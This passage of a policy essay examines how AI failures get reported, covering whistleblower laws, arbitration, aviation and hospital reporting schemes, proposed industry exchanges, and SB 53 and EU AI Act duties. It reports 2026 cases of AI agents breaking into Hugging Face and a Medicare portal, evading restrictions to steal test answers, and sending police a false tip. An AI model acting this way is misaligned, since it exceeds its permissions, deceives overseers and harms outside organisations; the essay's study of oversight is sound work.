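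The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little protection because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Staff warnings can be valuable evidence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. The New York Times report appeared on September 29, more than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator who heard such warnings when employees first raised them could ask for records before a test goes wrong.

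California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires reports of some incidents and protects certain employees who raise concerns. Developers of the most advanced AI models may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

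SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the law's transparency requirements, so Sayidali and colleagues are slightly unfair to criticise it for covering only catastrophic risks. But it would not protect an engineer who reported that a triage system was delaying cancer diagnoses at one clinic.

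The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold, protecting employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if the company had broken no law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and twice the pay they had lost. The bill would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to settle these disputes in private.

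Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and it was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But AI legislation in general had stalled. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted 11 bills that had cleared committee by mid-September and none that had reached the House floor. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

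Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill could leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws. The defence amendment would cover contractors, which matters because an outside evaluator like METR may see records that few of the developer's own employees have read.

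A legal right to speak won't help much if retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Other employees can't tell which account is true, and may decide not to risk speaking up.

Either law would help researchers only indirectly. Both protect warnings to officials and managers, but not to newspapers or incident databases. An official who receives a warning may open an inquiry that produces no public report.

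### Disputes that never reach a court

Customers who are harmed can sue, and a lawsuit can make internal records public. Many AI companies' terms instead require arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and there is usually no public file. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 54.7% of the terms they examined and class waivers, which stop users from suing as a group, in 51.2%.

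Only 15.1% of the terms explicitly required confidential proceedings, but this understates the secrecy because some arbitration bodies and state laws impose confidentiality even when the terms don't. Even when the parties are free to talk, no court keeps a record of the proceedings that a researcher can request.

AI companies use arbitration clauses and class waivers less than other online businesses do. Newman and Sawicki cite a broader study that found arbitration clauses in 66% of online terms and class waivers in 65%. Most of the AI companies that require arbitration still let some claims go to court, usually small claims or intellectual property disputes. OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though few are likely to. Newman and Sawicki also mention a large sample in which just 0.2% of internet users clicked through to read the terms.

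Class waivers may hide more failures than arbitration does. Suppose a fault in a chatbot's billing costs 10,000 users $50 each. Their combined loss of $500,000 could justify a lawsuit and a demand for the company's records. But if a waiver requires them to bring claims individually, hardly any of them will spend a day arguing over $50, so there may never be a court or arbitration record of the fault.

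### What a settlement takes away

Many lawsuits that reach court end in a private settlement. In January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had agreed to settle cases brought by families who blamed the chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. The filings didn't give the terms. Anyone can still read the families' complaints and a 2025 ruling that allowed much of one case to proceed. But the public lost a trial, where lawyers could have questioned the companies' witnesses and shown internal records in open court.

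The terms of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books are public because the case was a class action, and a judge has to review a class settlement before it can bind the whole class. Contract clauses that waive the right to bring or join a class action therefore block one of the few kinds of settlement whose terms researchers can normally read.

Estimates of how much courts conceal depend on what researchers count. In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases. In nearly all of those with sealed agreements, the complaint was still public. A 2019 Reuters investigation examined 115 of the largest groups of defective-product lawsuits in federal courts over about 20 years. It found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in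 about half of them, and had given no explanation in 85% of those.

The two findings are compatible. Most settlements are private contracts that are never filed with a court, so a judge has nothing to seal and the 2004 count would not include them. Reuters chose very large cases in which companies had a lot to hide, and counted evidence that judges sealed during a case, whether or not the case settled. Lawsuits over a widely used AI product would probably resemble the Reuters cases more than an average civil case, although neither study included any AI lawsuits.

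### Who benefits from silence

There is a good case for letting people settle in private. The patient whose letter the system misfiled may not want neighbours to know about the cancer. A company may pay to end a weak claim because a trial would cost more, and publishing the payment could make the company look guilty and attract more weak claims. If secrecy makes companies more willing to settle, injured people also get money sooner and avoid the risk of losing in court.

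But the two parties can profit from silence at other people's expense. Suppose the patient's claim is worth $300,000, and the provider expects that publicity would bring in 20 more patients with valid claims of $100,000 each. Silence is worth up to $2 million to the provider. It can offer the patient $500,000 to sign a non-disclosure clause, and both are better off than if they had settled openly for $300,000. The other 20 patients lose $2 million between them and may never know why their appointments came late. The provider's incentive to buy silence grows with the number of people a fault has harmed, so providers may offer the most money for secrecy when the fault is most dangerous.

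A settlement could protect the patient's privacy by removing their name and medical details, and keep the amount confidential, while leaving both sides free to describe how the system failed. A 1990 Florida law protects some of this disclosure. It forbids courts to conceal a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Applying such a rule to AI would mean deciding what counts as a hazard. One delayed letter might be a clerical error, and a provider that settles early can plausibly say that nobody has proved its system was at fault, so researchers would have to treat most of what they learned from settled cases as allegations.

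A narrower exception would avoid much of that argument. The clinic, the patient and the provider could keep their settlement private but agree that any of them may tell a regulator or a patient safety organisation what happened. Developers of certified hospital software already have to let their users make such reports, whatever the contract says.

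## Voluntary reporting protected by law

A doctor who can report a fault to a patient safety organisation may still worry about who will read the report. In a protected reporting scheme, a law limits how anyone may use or disclose the report. Reports usually go to a trusted intermediary, a body that receives confidential records and releases only de-identified results. The protection varies considerably among three US schemes, for aviation, hospitals and offshore drilling.

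### How pilots report mistakes to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

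The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to receive the reports because NASA doesn't punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976. Pilots send most of the reports, but anyone can send one, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which analysts can first use to contact the reporter if something is unclear. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA stamps the time on this strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete anything else that could identify the people involved.

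The pilot gets two kinds of protection. A regulation forbids the FAA to use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The FAA may still learn about the mistake in another way, for example from radar. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
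- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. The waiver is FAA policy, so the agency could change it more easily than it could change the regulation. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.

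In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes a typical case. A controller told Accascina to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and Accascina heard permission to enter. Nothing bad happened, and without a report probably nobody else would have learned that the phrases for permitting and refusing entry are easy to confuse.

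ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. Researchers can search a public database of de-identified accounts, but according to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify reports. Researchers can't easily verify them either, because the names have been removed.

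### Hospital analyses under the 2005 act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects organisations as well as individuals. A hospital or clinic signs up with a patient safety organisation, an often private body that the federal government has listed as qualified to analyse safety problems. The hospital or clinic collects incident reports in a separate internal system and sends them to that organisation, which looks for patterns across its members.

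The act calls the protected material "patient safety work product." This includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for the patient safety organisation and sends to it, the hospital's deliberations inside the separate system, and the organisation's own analysis. Opponents generally can't obtain this material for a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and no one can get it through a freedom-of-information request. The exceptions are narrow, such as one for evidence of a crime that a judge has reviewed in private. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable material can face a fine.

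The protection doesn't cover medical records, billing records or other original documents, or anything the hospital keeps separately for another purpose. In the clinic's case, the patient could still get the referral letter and the record showing that the triage system marked it "routine," but probably not the doctor's analysis of why. The protection resembles legal privilege, except that no lawyer has to direct the work, so the clinic's technicians can read the analysis and fix the system.

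Most of the court disputes have been about documents with two purposes. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator see Walgreens' internal incident reports about three pharmacists, because Walgreens had prepared the reports for its patient safety organisation. Other courts have given less protection when state law required the hospital to keep the record anyway. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a hospital couldn't use the act to withhold information that state rules made it report. It relaxed this rule in 2016, saying that judges needn't examine records in the protected system if the hospital had met its state duties.

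Florida's Supreme Court went furthest, ruling in 2017 that the federal act didn't override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents, as long as Florida law required those records. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The federal health department had taken a similar position in 2016 guidance, which said that hospitals can't use the act to withhold records they need to meet outside obligations.

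If a new law required clinics to keep a log of AI errors, the act would probably not protect the log, even if a clinic had been sending the same facts to a patient safety organisation for years. The clinic could still protect its analysis, but it would have to keep it separate from the log.

HHS OIG examined these organisations in 2019 and found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one. Nearly all of those hospitals called the relationship valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped them prevent later events. Hospitals also said they were unsure how far the legal protection reached, which is understandable given the rulings. Some that hadn't joined thought it would duplicate their existing safety work. The first results from a national database meant to combine the organisations' data were published only in 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the act.

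The 80% figure is the hospitals' opinion, since nobody can observe events that didn't happen. It can be checked against HHS OIG's own study of harmed patients, which found that hospitals still missed about half of the harmful events in October 2018, almost ten years after the act's detailed rules took effect. Hospitals often missed events because staff didn't recognise them as harm, which a promise of confidentiality can't change.

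### Offshore drilling and statistical secrecy

SafeOCS collects reports of accidents, near misses and equipment failures from companies that drill for oil and gas in US federal waters. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it under an agreement with the offshore safety regulator. Some reports are voluntary, but the regulator requires others, mainly those about failures of safety equipment.

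The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which also covers answers to government surveys, protects the reports. The bureau may use them only for statistics. It can't give an identifiable report to the offshore regulator, a court or a journalist, and an employee who wilfully reveals one risks up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The company gets no immunity. If a worker is injured, the regulator can still investigate and the worker's lawyers can demand the company's own records.

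If several reports describe the same faulty valve, the bureau can publish the pattern, but this strict secrecy prevents it from telling the regulator which rig to inspect. Statistical agencies also avoid publishing figures that would let readers work out who supplied them. That is manageable when many companies drill wells. But with about five developers of the most advanced AI models, a table showing two escapes from test environments might identify the companies to anyone who reads the news.

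| | ASRS | 2005 patient safety act | SafeOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots and other aviation workers | Hospitals, clinics and their staff | Offshore companies and their workers |
| Who receives the reports | NASA | A listed patient safety organisation | A federal statistical agency |
| Use the law bars | Punishment by the FAA | Most use in court, and freedom-of-information requests | Any identifiable use except statistics |
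| What falls outside | Accidents and crimes; a late report also loses the waiver | Original records, and records that other rules require | The company's own copies |
| What the public sees | Selected de-identified accounts, alerts and a newsletter | Mostly summary statistics | Statistics and analysis |

### Denmark's experiment with confidentiality

The physicians who told researchers they would report more if the law protected them were predicting their own behaviour. Denmark has counts of reports from before and after a change in its law, which had earlier changed in the opposite direction.

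Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, gives the history from inside the Danish aviation regulator. In 1997 the freedom-of-information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, presumably because pilots were reporting fewer incidents rather than having fewer.

Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the new system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others had to report incidents, and could be fined if they didn't. In return, a person who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined at work. The exceptions were accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports became exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and an official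 who broke their confidentiality committed an offence.

ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference, describes the first two years of the Danish system. Reports of problems during flights had risen by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of these, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, and many of those described types of event that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, and by March 2007 the total number of reports had reached 20,722, or about 3,700 a year, according to Christensen.

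This is good evidence that the changes worked as a whole, but weaker evidence that protection alone did. The 2001 law made reporting compulsory as well as safe, and the new system came with new forms and guidance. ICAO's paper also doesn't give the earlier year it used for comparison, so some of the rise may have been a recovery from the 1997 disclosure. If pilots had filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, for example, a 75% rise from the 1998 figure would give about 88, still fewer than in 1996. Both accounts also come from the regulator that had asked for the law.

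The fall after 1997 is better evidence about the effect of confidentiality, because it wasn't confounded by a new reporting duty. It is a single case, and the regulator didn't publish a comparison with a similar country. But the size and speed of the drop are hard to explain if pilots didn't care who read their reports.

The EU adopted a similar approach in a 2003 directive, and then in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The regulation requires aviation workers to report some events, generally within 72 hours, and requires countries to run voluntary schemes for reporting the rest. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments must not start proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or very serious disregard of an obvious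 risk.

A law can remove the threat of prosecution without removing the other reasons people don't report. Hudson writes in *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation reporting, that people may worry about looking unprofessional or bringing their superiors unwelcome news. Christensen's list of factors that affect reporting also includes whether people know about the system, find it easy to use and see any benefit from it.

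### More reports don't mean fewer accidents

Denmark's early reports showed many cases in which an aircraft might have entered a runway without permission, a mistake called a runway incursion. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the number of incursions in Danish private aviation:

| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incursions | 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

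Christensen interprets the figures as gradual improvement, and this may be right. The problem was mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, so a targeted campaign could plausibly have fixed it. But the count more than doubled in the year after the campaign began, perhaps because pilots had learned what to report. If so, some of the later fall could have come from worse reporting. The figures also don't show how many private flights there were each year.

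ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows the same problem in a separate US scheme, in which aviation companies' employees report safety issues. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review attributes the fall partly to seasonal effects and safer flying, but accepts that employees may have reported fewer of the issues they saw.

Dividing reports by flights gives the rate at which people file reports, which is different from the rate at which things go wrong. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. Even adjusted for the hours each group worked, these counts wouldn't show that mechanics make fewer mistakes, because pilots may know the scheme better, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a violation has a strong reason to file within 10 days.

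In the early 2000s, NASA tried to measure actual incident rates by telephoning a sample of pilots and asking what they had experienced. This method is better in principle because it reaches people who would never file a report. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found enough faults in the survey to advise against using the published data to track trends.

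Voluntary reports are much better at revealing hazards that nobody was counting. One clear account of a confusing instruction can justify changing the wording, whether the confusion happens ten times a year or a thousand. NASA lists several changes that drew on ASRS reports, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA also says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

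### Where a report about AI can go now

The clinic could send its analysis of the misfiled letters to a patient safety organisation today. The 2005 act covers safety problems in healthcare whatever their cause, so it doesn't need a special category for AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the health department to work with these organisations on a framework for recording clinical errors caused by AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals share AI safety events confidentially through channels such as patient safety organisations.

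There seems to be no public count of the AI reports these organisations receive. Even a good count would miss cases in which the doctor blamed a busy department and never mentioned the software. The act's protection is for healthcare providers, so the company that sold the triage system can't use it for its own investigation. The clinic can send that company its protected analysis only under an exception, such as written permission from every healthcare provider the analysis identifies.

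No equivalent scheme covers most AI failures outside healthcare. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would fill part of the gap. Under one, companies would share incidents with each other, and under the other, anyone could report a flaw.

### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations. The alliance formed on July 27, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined when the draft came out on August 4, although their models caused most of the year's best-known agent incidents.

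Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into somebody else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member that had believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report. The rule would therefore cover several of the 2026 cases that were explained this way, whether or not the explanation was honest. It wouldn't cover the clinic's case, because the triage system only missorted letters.

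The draft has several deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

The 72-hour deadline appears in Cybersecurity Dive, which adds that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the public report.

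Suppose OpenAI had been a member when it breached the Australian Medicare portal, and the deadlines had run from August 12, by which time it had documented the breach. SAFE would have received a report by August 18, and the public would have had a preliminary account by September 11, almost two weeks before the Australian prime minister's announcement. The most important deadline for Services Australia, "as soon as possible," would also have been the easiest to stretch.

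SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation, the open-source organisation that published the draft, promises neutral governance in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), with no single company or part of the industry controlling the findings. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers." In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so there are no results to judge yet.

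SAFE's backers compare it to ASRS, but Accascina points out that no public body has the role NASA has in ASRS. Companies that may have caused the incidents would help design the categories and decide which lessons the public sees. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. That seems a sensible minimum, since a clinic that runs an AI agent is unlikely to join an alliance of technology companies to learn what went wrong elsewhere.

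### One report to many developers

FLARE-AI, which came out a month earlier, is a tool for outsiders to report AI flaws. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), written by the tool's makers, explains that the same trick often works on several AI systems, so a researcher who finds one may need to warn a dozen organisations. Filling in their separate forms can take a day or more.

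FLARE-AI has six required questions and up to about 30 fields, and shows only the fields that fit the case. It produces a single machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should get it. When it launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Reporters had to download the file and send it to the others themselves.

The tool makes reporting easier, but it doesn't protect reporters from legal action. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that outside researchers lack legal protection, and proposes wording developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. Such a promise binds only the developer that makes it. A researcher who finds a flaw in 12 developers' systems would need a promise from each, and could still be prosecuted.

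### What a private exchange cannot promise

SAFE has the same limitation. Suppose an AI company sends it a report admitting that engineers had ignored two warnings. The members can sign an agreement not to leak the report, and can sue a member who does, but the victims' lawyers aren't bound by that agreement and can ask a court to order the company or SAFE to hand the report over. Axios notes that the draft has no formal safe harbour. It couldn't create one, because a private agreement can't bind courts or regulators. Privilege has to come from a legislature or the courts, and only the authorities can promise not to punish the company.

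Sending the report to SAFE could even leave the company worse off. If the report contains advice from lawyers, sharing it with outsiders may end the attorney-client privilege. A government observer who saw it might also be free to act on it, unless the observer's agency had a rule like the FAA's.

NASA avoids much of this risk by not keeping the reporter's name. SAFE would find that hard to copy, because it would ask members to preserve prompts, credentials and detailed records of what an agent did, and would expect a repair update from the same company 90 days later. Engineers need this evidence, but an opponent in a lawsuit would ask for it too. Removing the company's name may not help much either, because readers could probably tell which company filed a report about 1,200 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models.

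The evidence could also attract thieves, because a database of recent AI break-ins would include the methods that worked. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered views from 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents. The experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams already exchange a lot of information about attacks, but they mostly share what an attacker did to them. SAFE would ask companies to admit what their own systems did to somebody else. Companies would probably share minor incidents readily but consult their lawyers before sharing serious ones.

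### Should AI companies get a pilot's immunity?

Congress or a state could give SAFE, or a public version of it, the legal protection it lacks. One objection is that an AI company isn't like a pilot. NASA states in a filing that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot gains nothing by mishearing an instruction and could die as a result. An AI company may earn a great deal by releasing a system too early, while other people bear much of the risk.

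The FAA's conditions would also fit a company badly. A pilot can reasonably go five years without a violation, but a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks probably can't, so requiring a clean record would soon exclude the companies with the most to report. Without that requirement, a company could make the same mistake every month and avoid the penalty each time by filing a report.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, noted that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report, while the public usually learns what an AI company's agents did only when the company chooses to disclose it. This dependence on disclosure weakens both oversight and the incentive to report. A pilot values the waiver because the FAA may already know about the violation, but a company that expects nobody to find out has little use for protection. Immunity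 would therefore probably work better alongside audits or compulsory logs.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Without any protection, the most honest companies in a voluntary scheme are therefore at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena mainly recommend mandatory reporting, but they also want clear rules on confidentiality and would let companies combine and anonymise some of what they report.

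A law can protect a report without granting immunity for the harm reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for the most advanced AI, treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the other rules. None of the three US schemes would remove that liability. The FAA's waiver covers the FAA's own penalties and doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. Hospitals can still lose malpractice cases, and offshore companies can still have to pay for spills. A law for AI could make the same distinction, much like the privilege proposed for cyber breaches.

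The law could also give employees the strongest protection and leave the company fully liable, which is closer to what Denmark did. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue after a monitoring alert. If they could have reported that decision to a public intermediary within 72 hours without risking their jobs, somebody outside the company might have seen the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face in July. However, the staff would first have had to recognise that the alert was worth reporting.

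## Mandatory reporting to regulators and what they keep confidential

A legal duty to report applies whether or not an employee is brave enough to speak up or the company wants to disclose. But it covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, and the regulator who receives the report may have to keep it secret. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that their AI agents have broken out of a test. The main reporting duties come from three US states and the EU.

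### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 requires companies that train frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add similar reporting duties at the beginning of 2027.

According to Arnold and Llerena, the three laws define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three kinds require actual harm, from a single bodily injury to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the episode shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

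The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some uses in healthcare, hiring and policing. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this definition, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

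| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | A new state oversight office | Early 2027 |
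| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | A state agency | Early 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most serious disruption | The national authority where the incident happened | When the rules for high-risk systems apply |

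The clinic's misfiled letter would not count as an incident in any of the three states. Article 73 might cover it, since a ten-week delay in treating cancer could be serious harm to health. But the provider has to report only after finding a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If everyone blames the delay on a busy department, no report is required. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the triage system counts as a medical device, the provider would report most of its failures to the device authorities under older rules.

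Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the states' computing threshold in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that the risk from an AI agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it than on how much computing went into its training. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model that anyone can download often can't see what users do with it, so Matias and Zhang want other companies in the supply chain to have to report too.

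### What the public will learn from the reports

A report under SB 53 can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how the company noticed the incident, how long it took to respond, and whether anything similar had happened before.

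Nobody can obtain these reports through a public-records request. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The news site CalMatters reports that the copies lawmakers receive may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets.

The public instead gets an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of official reports. The summary won't name the models and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

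If the first summary lists two incidents, readers won't know whether one company had both, or how much people used the models involved. If it lists none, that could mean nothing serious happened, or that companies missed what happened or decided it fell below the threshold. California could help by publishing how many reports it received and how many it rejected, since members of the public can file reports too.

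Arnold and Llerena worry that even officials won't see enough information. Some state laws restrict who may receive what companies report about the risks of using their own unreleased models, so a warning relevant to national security could stay with an Illinois agency that has little power to act on it.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It also lets the Commission and member states share such information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's failure from EU authorities, which Arnold and Llerena encourage. Such an agreement would not give academics studying the same failure access to the information.

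### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests this is because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it could qualify only under the deception category.

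It is debatable whether the incident meets each of the three conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, which could count as deception, but they may only have been using every means available to finish their task. The second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with no injuries is much less serious than the mass harm the law describes.

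Arnold and Llerena also think the definition puts events in the wrong order. A company usually has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but a report is supposed to start that investigation. A company that investigates less will have less reason to think it must report.

A broader definition wouldn't have brought the news out any sooner, though, because OpenAI announced its role the day after it found the connection, well within a 72-hour deadline. Reporting would have been more useful in May and June, when only OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs. A state would have to require near-miss reports to learn of those signs.

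OpenAI has asked for a smaller change. The company had opposed SB 53 but now wants it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in well but would miss much of what happened in 2026. Anthropic's model filled in a real visa form and sent police a false tip, and neither act seems to have compromised anyone's confidential information. OpenAI's posts on the abandoned German wiki would probably fall outside the definition too. Whether the definition covers the Medicare breach is arguable, because the Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

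California may still go further. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. He had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill two years earlier.

### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta explain that the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

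The other argument is about timing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say this means the Act doesn't cover incidents during testing. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its agents ended up attacking a real company. A court might reasonably decide that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, though the legislators who wrote it probably never considered such a case.

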